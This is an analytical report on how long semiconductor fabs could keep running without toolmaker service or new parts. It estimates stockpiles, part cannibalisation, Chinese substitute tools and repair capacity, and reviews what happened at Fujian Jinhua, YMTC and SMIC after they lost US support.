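Tool families differ as much in the outside help available as in how they wear. Fuller found in *Tech War or Phony War* (2023) that Chinese companies supplied about a fifth of the etching equipment that YMTC bought in 2021 and a tenth of its deposition equipment. In inspection, they had hardly progressed beyond simple tasks such as checking bare wafers. KLA improves its inspection machines with data from the advanced fabs that use them, and newcomers lack that data. Chinese tool makers have grown since then, and a firm that builds etchers can also make etcher parts, though they may not fit a Lam machine.

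The table compares the tool families in a fab that gets no new parts and no help from the toolmakers. The tool counts come from Hassoun and colleagues' model, and the times are estimates based on the intervals above.

| Tool family | First trouble | Tools sharing the load | Parts from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | A few lasers overdue in the first month; serious losses after about 10 to 18 months | About 19 per type, counting all lithography | Hard: few firms make the lasers, lenses or stages |
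| Plasma etching | 2 to 6 weeks after edge rings run out | About 17 chambers per type | Easy for rings, hard for chucks |
| Deposition | 1 to 3 months | About 7 chambers per type | Moderate |
| Cleaning | 1 to 3 months | About 8 per type | Fairly easy |
| Inspection and measurement | Hidden drift within a few months; few outright stops | About 14 per type for checking lithography, 2 or 3 for defects | Very hard |

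Etching parts and EUV droplet generators are the most urgent shortages for an isolated fab with few spare parts in stock. A Chinese DUV fab under a full allied ban has more time. Its immersion machines could outlast its etchers, but it has a better chance of finding etching parts in China. Its yield would probably fall before many machines stopped, because it has no good replacement for KLA's support.

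Spare capacity delays the effect on output. In the model, the average type of etcher has 17 chambers, which are busy 84% of the time they are available. It could lose two chambers and still keep up, but losing three would make it the bottleneck. The average type of deposition tool could lose only one of its seven chambers.

Even a fab with plenty of parts could lose output if its repairs took longer. Hassoun and colleagues assume that each tool breaks down about once a week, and their figures imply that repairing an etching chamber takes about four hours. If the average repair took two days because nobody could consult the maker, the chamber's availability would fall from 88.5% to about 71%. The etchers need about 74% availability to process all the wafers the fab starts, so they would slow the whole line.

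## Stockpiles, substitute parts and repair without the maker

The failure times so far apply to a fab that gets no new parts and cannot repair what breaks. A real fab would first use up its stocks, then strip idle machines for parts, and meanwhile look for other suppliers and repairers. These measures would delay failure much longer for some kinds of tool than for others.

### Spare parts in nearby depots

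Neither chipmakers nor tool makers publish how many spare parts they hold. ASML's claim to fill more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours allows a rough estimate of its stock.

Suppose a depot receives new stock two weeks after ordering it. The example fab with 20 EUV machines uses about 20 droplet generators a month, or about ten in two weeks. Demand varies, so the depot needs about 18 in stock to have a 99% chance of not running out before the new stock arrives. After a cut-off, those 18 would last less than a month. For a part that fails once a month across the whole fab, three units would almost always cover the two-week wait, and after a cut-off they would last about three months.

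A fab can get excellent service in peacetime even if local stocks of spare parts are small. ASML can fly parts in from elsewhere within a day, so the local depot may not hold those that rarely fail. The fab might also have to share the depot with neighbouring fabs.

Access to spare parts also depends on who owns the depot. ASML would probably let a blockaded Taiwanese fab use the parts it stores in Taiwan, and an invader could seize them. Under a service ban, ASML could not release its stock in China, so a Chinese fab could count only on parts it had already bought. Chinese fabs have had since April 2026 to buy extra parts, but nobody outside them knows how many they now have.

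### How long process materials keep

Process materials are harder to stockpile than metal and ceramic parts because many of them spoil. The table gives typical shelf lives, but individual products vary, and suppliers print an expiry date on each container.

| Material | Typical storage life | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for DUV and EUV | 6 to 12 months, refrigerated | Ingredients slowly react, and particles form |
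| Polishing slurry | 6 to 12 months | Abrasive grains settle or clump together |
| Hydrogen peroxide for cleaning | About a year | It breaks down into water and oxygen |
| Stable gases in cylinders, such as neon and argon | Many years | Only the number of cylinders |
| Unstable gases, such as diborane | 6 months to 2 years | The gas decomposes, faster when warm |
| Liquid helium in its shipping container | About 6 weeks | Heat leaks in and the helium boils off |

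Photoresist sets the firmest limit on stockpiling. A fab can make its edge rings last twice as long by running half as many wafers, but resist ages in the refrigerator even if the fab doesn't use it. A fab therefore can't build up a two-year stock of resist that has a nine-month storage life. The expiry date is cautious, though, so a fab could test old resist on monitor wafers, filter it again, and keep using it for coarse layers once it was too unreliable for fine ones.

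Helium could run out sooner. Etching machines use it to cool wafers, and Taiwan imports its supply. A fab can recover and reuse some of its helium if it has installed the equipment. It can also store helium as compressed gas, though cylinders hold far less than a tank of liquid. Nitrogen and oxygen come from plants that separate air, so a fab can keep getting them as long as those plants have electricity.

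These limits apply mainly to an isolated Taiwan, since Chinese fabs and a captor could still get supplies from the mainland. But China has relied on Japanese suppliers for the best photoresists, and switching resists means readjusting the dose and etching steps for every layer that uses the new one.

### What "340 stockpiled machines" means

Chinese companies have stockpiled whole machines as well as parts. McGuire told Congress that they bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and that Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of sales, which gives the same number. McGuire's figure is therefore probably an estimate based on that percentage rather than a count of deliveries.

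In autumn 2026, a larger figure of about 340 stockpiled machines began to circulate. It comes from an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz, 2026) dates to September. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) made the analysis widely known. The figure is unrelated to the 340 EUV machines that ASML says it has made in total.

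According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), the figure of 343 covers every immersion machine delivered to China since 2012. Many have been printing chips for years, and the Centre does not know how many still work. "Stockpiled" therefore suggests far more unused machines than the analysis supports. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* uses the same word for machines that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has already used to make 7-nanometre chips.

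Some of the machines are probably in storage or waiting for a new fab. The Centre estimates that Chinese firms bought 90 of one model, the NXT:1980i, in 2024 and another 89 in 2025, so more than half the fleet arrived in two years. WinFuture notes that nobody can check these numbers against ASML's published accounts. *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, cites a Financial Times report that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Machines bought for fabs that do not exist yet are the closest thing to a true reserve, but no public source gives their number.

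### Using an unopened machine for parts

An unopened machine is good insurance against random faults because it contains one of every part, including parts so reliable that nobody would have thought to store them. A fab with ten machines in crates has ten of each circuit board, motor and lens. If a particular board fails once a year across the whole fab, the crates hold a ten-year supply.

The same crated machines are a much less useful source of parts that wear out. In a fab with 40 immersion machines whose laser chambers each last about a year and a half, technicians would replace two or three chambers a month. Ten unopened machines would supply ten chambers, enough for about four months. A fab would do better to buy spare chambers separately and keep whole machines for rare failures.

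Buying whole machines for their parts is also expensive. WinFuture puts the cost of the 2024 and 2025 purchases at more than 11.6 billion euros, or about 65 million euros per machine. A government that regards the chips as strategic might accept this cost, especially since it can still install any machines it does not strip.

Crated machines need some care in storage because seals harden, batteries in the electronics run down, and moisture can damage optics. A machine stored badly for five years may be a poor source of parts. The parts also have to fit the machine being repaired. Finding a match is much easier because about 270 of the 343 machines are NXT:1980i models, although ASML has sold several versions of that model.

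### Taking parts from idle machines

Cannibalisation means taking working parts from one machine to keep others running. If four machines are idle and each needs a different part, technicians can strip one to repair the other three. If all four need the same part, stripping one doesn't help, because none of them contains a working copy.

With perfect swapping, the number of idle machines equals the shortage of the scarcest part, rather than the sum of all the shortages. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 parts can each stop an EUV machine and each fails once in 100 years, so a fab with 20 such machines would have about 200 faults a year. With no spares and no swapping, about 18 of the 20 machines would be idle after three months. With perfect swapping, the faults would be spread over 1,000 kinds of part, so the fab would seldom be short of more than three of any kind and would lose about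 three machines in the first year.

Real parts do not fail so evenly. If one weak component caused 5% of the faults, the fab would lose about eight machines to that component alone within a year, however well it swapped other parts between machines. Parts that wear out with use are the extreme case. After a few months, every etching chamber needs a new edge ring, and the rings in idle chambers are worn too. Moving half-worn parts between machines keeps a few machines running longer but does not add to the parts' total remaining life.

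Swapping also takes more labour than an ordinary repair. Technicians have to remove a good part from the donor machine without damaging it, fit it in the second machine and recalibrate. They may let in dirt each time they open a vacuum vessel. Some modules carry calibration data for the machine they came from, and the control software may reject a replacement until someone with the right access registers it. Without the tool maker's diagnostics, a crew may have to swap several good parts before finding the bad one.

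The share of capacity a fab loses by stripping a tool for parts also depends on how many similar tools it has. Stripping one of 17 etching chambers removes about 6% of that group's capacity. If a fab has only two or three defect inspection machines of a type, stripping one removes a half or a third.

China could sacrifice many immersion machines if it cared mainly about AI chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, aims for 1.6 million processor dies (the bare chips before packaging) in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 dies and 30% of them work, Huawei would need about 67,000 wafers a year. The institute counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip, some of them repeated, so this estimate assumes 110 exposures per wafer. The institute also puts each machine's theoretical limit at 2.4 million exposures a year. At half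 that rate, six or seven machines could do all the printing. Even if the true number is five times higher, China would need only a tenth of its fleet.

The machines are spread across several companies, though, and most are busy with memory and older chips. Beijing would have to order their owners to give them up. Moving a 50-tonne lithography machine and setting it up again is normally ASML's work. SMIC would also need enough etching, deposition and inspection tools to process the same wafers.

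### Chinese-made tools and parts

A fab can also replace foreign machines and parts with Chinese ones. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites figures from the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei showing that Chinese machines made up 35% of the equipment installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. They made up only about 23% of the fabs' equipment purchases by value that year, so fabs evidently buy the simpler, cheaper machines at home first. McGuire gives a domestic market share of 14% for 2023, so the share by value has also been rising quickly.

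The average combines very different figures for different types of tool. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* describes Chinese suppliers as near or past parity in cleaning, etching, deposition and heat treatment. They have about 18% of the lithography market, but none of the EUV market. Their share in measurement is apparently about 25%, though a misprint in the article makes that figure uncertain. The lithography share must come largely from older, coarser machines, because Chinese immersion machines had barely entered production.

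The national average of 35% is also a poor guide to any particular fab. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has more than 50% Chinese equipment, a share the government is said to require unofficially for new capacity. Older fabs, including those where SMIC developed its 7-nanometre process, probably have less. Even a fab with 90% Chinese equipment can stop for lack of the other 10%. McGuire judged in 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could make chips of the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004.

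Substitute parts may spread faster than substitute machines. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quotes an unnamed speaker on Chinese copies of a Lam etching machine. He called the 2010 copy "pretty crummy" but said that by 2023 "every single component is the same", so spare parts for the original also fit the copy. If he is right, parts made for the copy should fit many of the Lam machines already in Chinese fabs. However, this is one person's account of one type of machine, and a copied part that fits may still wear faster or shed more particles.

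Chinese tool makers also depend on foreign suppliers. McGuire reports that Japanese and other allied firms still sell them components after the United States stopped most American sales, and he names the United States and Japan as the two largest sources. The MATCH Act's covered facilities include Chinese tool makers, so a full allied ban could both cut off a fab's foreign machines and slow the companies that make the substitutes. The Chinese firms could redesign around the missing components, but they would have to prove each new design in a fab.

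The table shows what substitutes exist for each kind of tool.

| Tool | Chinese machines | Other sources of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | In wide use | Many industrial suppliers |
| Etching | In wide use | Copied parts, ceramics firms and second-hand machines; few sources of chucks |
| Deposition | In wide use, but not for every film | Copied and refurbished parts |
| Inspection and measurement | Mostly for simpler tasks | Second-hand machines; few makers of optics and detectors |
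| DUV immersion | First production models in 2026 | Some stages and sensors; few sources of lasers and lenses |
| EUV | One reported prototype | None known outside ASML's supply chain |

Most of these sources help only fabs in China or under Chinese control. If Taiwan were isolated, it could not import second-hand etchers, but it has capable machine shops and firms that clean chamber parts, so it could remake rings and nozzles as long as it had silicon, quartz and ceramic.

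### Chinese immersion machines

A Chinese-made immersion lithography machine would slow the decline more than any other substitute, since fabs could replace ASML machines as they failed. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started mass production and planned to deliver machines to major chipmakers that year. Official plans had called for such machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

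Chinese-made immersion machines are being built but do not yet provide useful capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reports that SMIC has been testing one since September 2025 and wants to bring it into its production lines from 2027. The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure, but nobody has published its speed or its overlay, which determines whether it can do the multi-patterning that AI chips require. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of such machines in two to five years.

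@lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, is more sceptical and thinks even 2030 is too early for China to match the immersion machines it can no longer buy. The author has worked in lithography for 30 years and is probably the Graphien who wrote about ASML's machines in 2024. The author says Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's and still cannot get into advanced fabs. But Nikon has to win over customers who can choose ASML, while Chinese fabs under a full ban would have no such choice and would put up with a slower, less reliable machine. The Nikon comparison is therefore better evidence about ordinary competition than about a cut-off.

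### Who would do the repairs

The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. For about 350 machines, that means roughly 700 visits a year, or two a day. If each visit took four engineers a week, 60 or 70 people could do all of them. China could certainly find that many engineers, but it is much less clear that they would have the necessary knowledge, parts and software.

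Three groups could supply some of the knowledge needed to repair tools without the maker. A fab's own technicians already do routine work. Former employees of the tool makers know the repair procedures, and ASML has employed many local engineers in China who could change employers after a ban. Independent firms already refurbish chamber parts and older DUV machines, though many of these firms are in countries that would join the ban.

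Chinese fabs seem to have already used outside help on immersion machines. Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that fabs making AI chips have improved the performance of their ASML machines. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* explains that new stages and sensors can improve overlay and recover some of the performance lost to age. If the fabs made these upgrades without ASML, they can probably replace the same stages and sensors when they break. But ASML was still servicing the machines at the time, so its engineers may have been available to fix anything that went wrong.

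@lithos_graphein goes further and argues that a service ban would "unlock" lithography for China. Once ASML left, Aishengna could take over servicing about 350 machines and copy them part by part. It could also collect the data the machines produce, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which the fabs cannot see. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, likewise expects others to take over the servicing. McGuire, by contrast, thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

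The hidden data make a quick takeover less likely. If fabs cannot see the data today, neither they nor Aishengna will be able to use them to diagnose faults on the day ASML leaves. Someone would first have to get past the software protections and learn what thousands of signals mean. Aishengna also has little experience of machines in daily production. @lithos_graphein's argument is quite plausible over five years. In the first year, however, lasers would probably wear out and unfamiliar faults appear faster than a new service organisation could learn to deal with them, unless it had hired many former ASML staff. YMTC kept producing after its American engineers left in 2022, but it still had ASML's help with lithography.

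### The Chinese EUV prototype and the suspected machine

Possible substitutes for EUV machines are much further from being ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, who had studied components from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. ASML replied that copying its technology was "no small feat" and that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, according to a copy of the story on SemiWiki.

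The UBS analysts compared Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's and placed the Chinese effort roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Patents are an imperfect measure of a secret programme, and a follower who knows that a design works can avoid many dead ends. But a captured fab would need production-grade droplet generators and collectors within months, and a laboratory that has not yet made chips is unlikely to be able to supply either in the next year or two.

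Gilli and colleagues note that the US Commerce Department has published no evidence for its suspicion in June 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that ASML denied shipping any EUV system to China, or any component designed specifically for one. Liu adds that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea because a system weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation and calibration. The denial covers only ASML's own shipments, so it does not rule out parts having reached China through someone else, though a complete working machine there remains unlikely.

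### Whether having the machines means being able to maintain them

Gilli and colleagues argue that the answer to the June suspicion matters less than it seems. Engineers who took an EUV machine apart could learn how its components work and see some of the design choices, but would still lack the experience and suppliers needed to run it competitively.

The history of EUV supports them. ASML designed the machines and had access to every drawing and supplier, yet it still took years to raise availability to around 90%. The Chinese prototype also supports them, because it had still not printed a chip even though former ASML engineers worked on it.

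Gilli and colleagues' argument is strongest for a single smuggled machine. A captured Taiwanese fab would be different because its machines would already be installed, calibrated and printing chips. It would also have maintenance records, working recipes and, if the captor could make them stay, trained technicians. The captor would not need to reproduce the machines or compete with anyone. Gilli and colleagues' standard is "competitive performance and scale", but a captor might be content with a tenth of normal output.

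An occupier would also have many machines to strip for parts. Suppose Taiwan has 100 EUV machines, slightly fewer than Baazil and Koc estimate, with droplet generators that last 700 hours and are half worn on average. The generators would have about 35,000 hours left in total. If the occupier ran only ten machines and used the other 90 for parts, the ten could run for 3,500 hours, or nearly five months. With newer generators that last three times as long, they could run for more than a year. In either case, they would print only as many wafers in total as all 100 machines would have printed before their generators ran out.

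This assumes that technicians can cool a generator, move it and restart it without blocking its nozzle, and that parts from different EUV models fit each other. Neither is certain. Random faults would be less of a problem because 90 machines could supply parts for the other ten. The occupier would thus have several months to learn maintenance, with real machines to practise on and former ASML staff to teach it if it could recruit them. But China would also have to be able to manufacture new droplet generators by the time the last old ones wore out.

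## What happened to fabs that lost service

The estimates so far rest on wear rates, failure rates and guesses about stockpiles. Three Chinese chipmakers have lost tool makers' support, and some of these numbers can be checked against their records. Fujian Jinhua lost support in 2018, before it began full production, and people close to the company expected it to stop within about five months. YMTC and SMIC lost their American support in 2022, and both have expanded since.

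The three outcomes are hard to compare directly because YMTC and SMIC kept support that Jinhua lost, and because something else changed at the same time in each case.

### Fujian Jinhua, from October 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company founded in February 2016 to make DRAM in the coastal city of Jinjiang. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* describes a $6 billion plant with about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. The company was within months of its deadline to start full-scale production of about 60,000 a month. Its technology came from United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that had sent about 300 engineers to help. Engineers from ASML and KLA also worked in the fab, advising Jinhua's staff on how to use the two suppliers' machines.

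At the end of October 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American exports to Jinhua. American prosecutors then charged the company with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the ban. KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers, and ASML's left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. According to Bloomberg, many Jinhua employees did not know the foreign engineers were leaving until they had gone, so the engineers probably had little time to pass on what they knew. UMC suspended its joint development work with Jinhua on 31 October.

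The pilot line continued running at first. In November, Jinhua still intended to keep producing and was looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea. The Chinese tool maker Naura kept delivering machines, and trucks still brought in chemicals such as ammonia.

By early 2019 Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March, according to a Financial Times story republished by BusinessDay. More than 200 of the UMC engineers had returned home. Some left as soon as prosecutors announced the charges, but most left over the following two months, on UMC's advice. One person involved in the partnership said that Jinhua had "pretty much reached the end of the road", though it had made more progress on yield than people gave it credit for.

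Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* adds, citing Business Korea, that UMC had dissolved the team developing the DRAM technology and that Jinhua had given up on making DRAM. It takes the March deadline from the same Financial Times story, so the two articles count as one source for the date. The date was also a forecast, made by insiders a few weeks in advance.

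In 2025, McGuire told Congress that Jinhua "nearly went out of business". It did not become the large DRAM maker that Beijing had planned. CXMT, a Hefei company that was also trying to enter the DRAM market in 2018, filled that role instead.

CXMT is roughly comparable to Jinhua. Both companies recruited from the same small pool of engineers, and analysts at Samsung Securities wrote in November 2018 that most market watchers expected both to fail. Washington did not ban exports to CXMT at the time, and in July 2026 CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan in a share sale in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Chinese Memory Chipmaker YMTC Parent Files for $4.9 Billion IPO* (2026). Jinhua's project therefore probably failed because of the American measures and not just because the DRAM business is hard to enter. But the same measures also caused Jinhua to lose UMC, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect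 of losing the tool makers.

None of these accounts lists broken machines as a cause. Jinhua was short of materials and of people who knew how to run a DRAM line. Its tools were lightly used at 5,000 wafers a month, so parts that wear with use would have lasted longer than in a busy fab. But a pilot line has few machines of each type, perhaps only one of some, so a single breakdown could have stopped it, though nobody reported that happening.

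Jinhua also had little reason to keep operating. A plant built for 60,000 wafers a month loses money heavily at 5,000, and without foreign equipment it had no clear way to expand. Its managers may have planned to stop production while the plant was still physically able to run.

The case is better evidence of how quickly people leave. The tool makers' engineers left within days, but most of the engineers from UMC stayed for weeks and left only when their former employer advised them to. An American official told the Financial Times that some of the Taiwanese engineers seemed to fear the legal risks of working there. Local engineers in a captured Taiwanese fab might also leave over several months, and threats of prosecution from abroad could influence them as much as the occupier's actions.

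### YMTC, from October 2022

YMTC was already manufacturing chips when it lost its American support. It makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. According to Caixin, it began mass production of chips with 128 layers of memory cells in 2021 and 232 layers in 2022. Manufacturers make NAND flash by stacking many films and etching deep, narrow holes through the stack. A flash fab therefore depends heavily on deposition and etching machines, which are Lam's and Applied Materials' main business, and can use coarser lithography than a fab for AI processors.

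Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory (YMTC) in the week the new US rules took effect. In December 2022 the Commerce Department added YMTC to its Entity List, a blacklist that further restricts purchases of American goods.

YMTC had anticipated some of this. In the preceding weeks, it tried to buy as many machines and spare parts as it could from its American suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. One of Bloomberg's sources expected these stocks to keep some production lines running. But according to the Tom's Hardware article, it was unclear whether YMTC's own engineers could service the foreign tools, and if they could not, the company would eventually have to reduce or even stop production.

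#### The search for parts

Within a year, YMTC urgently needed replacement parts. Che reported in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier* (2023) that the company had stepped up work with Chinese equipment makers to copy parts for its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks. One source called the effort a matter of life or death. In June 2023, YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, said suppliers that could not keep their equipment running should buy it back. The timing fits the estimate that chucks last one to several years, since some would already have been old when the ban began.

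YMTC must also have found another source of edge rings, whether Chinese makers, other foreign suppliers or intermediaries. Its etchers were still running in August 2026, nearly four years after the October 2022 ban. At the model fab's rate of about 660 rings a month, they would have worn out about 30,000 in that time, and YMTC could hardly have bought that many in the few weeks before the ban.

The company also began to replace the machines themselves. By September 2024, Chinese firms such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech supplied tools for major production steps, although YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam for key ones, according to TechNode's summary of work by Bloomberg and the research firm TechInsights. The change led to more defects and lower yields in the newest chips made with Chinese equipment. Bamboo Works' *YMTC prepares for IPO* attributes a reduced layer count in one of YMTC's products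 to the limits of the tools the company could get.

These problems show how difficult it is to start production on unfamiliar machines. They are weaker evidence of how fast the old American machines deteriorated, because YMTC was introducing a new product and new tools at the same time.

#### Output up to 2026

YMTC's capacity has grown since the American engineers left. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* described a plan in 2025 to expand from about 130,000 wafers a month to 150,000. A brokerage estimate quoted by China Daily put capacity at about 140,000 in mid-2025, roughly a third of Samsung's. By August 2026, YMTC's first two fabs could together process about 160,000 wafers a month and were running at full capacity, according to Caixin. A third fab, designed for another 100,000, was due to start production by the end of the year.

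YMTC's market share rose faster. Bamboo Works cites an estimate that its share of the NAND market rose from 4% at the end of 2024 to 8.3% in early 2025. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Claims 13% of $46 Billion Global NAND Market* (2026) gives 13% for the first quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint estimated 14% of shipments for the second quarter. These estimates come from different firms and do not all measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* reports that YMTC ranked third by shipments but only fifth by revenue, because it sells mostly cheaper consumer products.

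YMTC's revenue has grown much faster than its output. Its parent company took in 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. But average NAND prices that quarter were 173% above the 2025 average, according to prospectus figures that Baptista reported for Reuters. At 2025 prices, the same sales would have brought in about 17.2 billion yuan, compared with a quarterly average of 15.8 billion in 2025. If its product mix stayed the same, the company sold only about 9% more memory than in an average quarter of 2025.

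High prices can also hide poor yields. The parent company's gross margin more than doubled to 76.8% in that quarter, so YMTC could have scrapped many more wafers than its competitors did and still made a large profit.

Total capacity also includes both old and new machines. Suppose a fab can process 100,000 wafers a month when service stops and 160,000 four years later. It might have kept all its old capacity and added 60,000, or lost 30,000 and added 90,000. YMTC's published figures do not separate old capacity from new. They do rule out a collapse, because Chinese suppliers could not have replaced most of a large fab's etching and deposition tools within the first year or two.

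The ban clearly slowed YMTC's expansion, which Caixin says the controls disrupted. According to a trade-press report copied to an internet forum, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, YMTC designed its second fab for 100,000 wafers a month but reportedly cut this to between 40,000 and 50,000 because it could not get foreign tools. The source is weak, but the explanation is plausible because a fab can use copied parts and experience to keep an existing line running, but not to equip an empty building.

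#### How much support YMTC kept

YMTC kept much of its support. ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to serve Chinese customers, and YMTC still depends on imported lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*.

Even the American withdrawal had gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that YMTC was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big tool makers for 2022 to 2024, though this period includes months before the ban. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Lam could legally sell an etching chamber made at its Malaysian factory to an advanced Chinese fab if no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Washington extended its controls to such sales in December 2024. Until then, YMTC may have been able to buy some American-brand machines and get help with them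 from engineers of other nationalities.

The company also had enough money. State-backed investors put in $7 billion shortly after the ban, and the AI boom later made its chips extremely profitable. With these advantages, a working fab kept running for nearly four years without normal support from the American companies that had made many of its etching, deposition and inspection tools. Any gradual decline in production was too small for outsiders to see.

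### SMIC's advanced lines

SMIC, which makes most of China's AI chips, is the most similar of the three to the fabs that a full allied ban would target. The US put it on the Entity List in December 2020, but the restrictions were lenient for machines that make older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP examined 262 applications by two tool makers for licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and found that the Commerce Department had approved 149. Most of the approvals probably concerned older chips.

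The advanced lines were still new when they lost American support. In mid-2022, analysts reported that SMIC had been shipping a 7-nanometre chip for mining Bitcoin since about July 2021. American engineers had to stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs about 15 months after those first shipments. According to McGuire, SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South, is now "completely cut off from all U.S. technology". But he also reported in November 2025 that Dutch and Japanese firms still had staff on site at SMIC's advanced fabs. ASML runs a repair centre in Beijing, and news reports in 2025 said it was upgrading the centre.

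The ban was only partial. In 2024, Chinese companies already under US restrictions still bought about $5 billion worth of goods and services from the five big tool makers. Most of this came from the two that had not withdrawn. ASML sold $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The three American firms sold $786 million. Their sales to these companies had fallen by 56% since 2022, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

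Some American tools also reached SMIC indirectly. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarises research on this by the think tank CSIS. Other Chinese firms, including SiEn and Pensun, legally bought etching, deposition and inspection machines by telling American suppliers that they would make only older chips. The machines then became available to SMIC, which would have delayed any decline.

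#### How many wafers SMIC makes

Estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ by a factor of six or more. The lowest is Morgan Stanley's, reported in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports a national estimate from the newspaper Nikkei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a much higher figure, which it calls conservative.

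| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | SMIC's wafers for AI chips, mainly Huawei's, in 2025 | 7,000 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | All Chinese output at 7 and possibly 5 nanometres, early 2026 | Under 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| CSIS's sources, via Wccftech | SMIC's target for 7 nanometres, end of 2025 | 50,000 |

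The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Morgan Stanley leaves out phone processors, and the two highest figures are for capacity and a target, which can both exceed actual output. These differences do not explain the gap between Nikkei and SemiAnalysis, however. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 wafers and China made fewer than 20,000, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would be idle. This is unlikely, because 15 chip companies are competing for limited space on these lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

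All of the estimates still point to growth since 2022, when production was small. SMIC also planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce (2025). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that capacity, however, makes older chips, whose production American firms may still support.

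The number of finished AI chips sold is weak evidence about the condition of SMIC's machines. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that many of the processor dies in Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC rather than SMIC.

#### Low yields and better chips

SMIC's yields on AI chips are low. CSIS put the share of fully working 7-nanometre chips at about 20%, and Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, fail to meet specification.

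SMIC's yields would probably be low even if the American engineers had stayed, because multi-patterning adds chances for error and the chips are very large. Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Its 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. If defects land at random and 20% of the larger dies work, about 38% of the smaller ones would. There is no record of SMIC's yields on 7-nanometre AI chips before the engineers left, so nobody can measure whether they fell.

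Meanwhile, SMIC's technology has improved. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examined a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's third-generation 7-nanometre process. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, and its transistors are about as dense as those of TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. SMIC used only DUV machines. Such a process needs very good overlay and etching, so at least some of SMIC's tools must have been in excellent condition nearly four years after American service ended.

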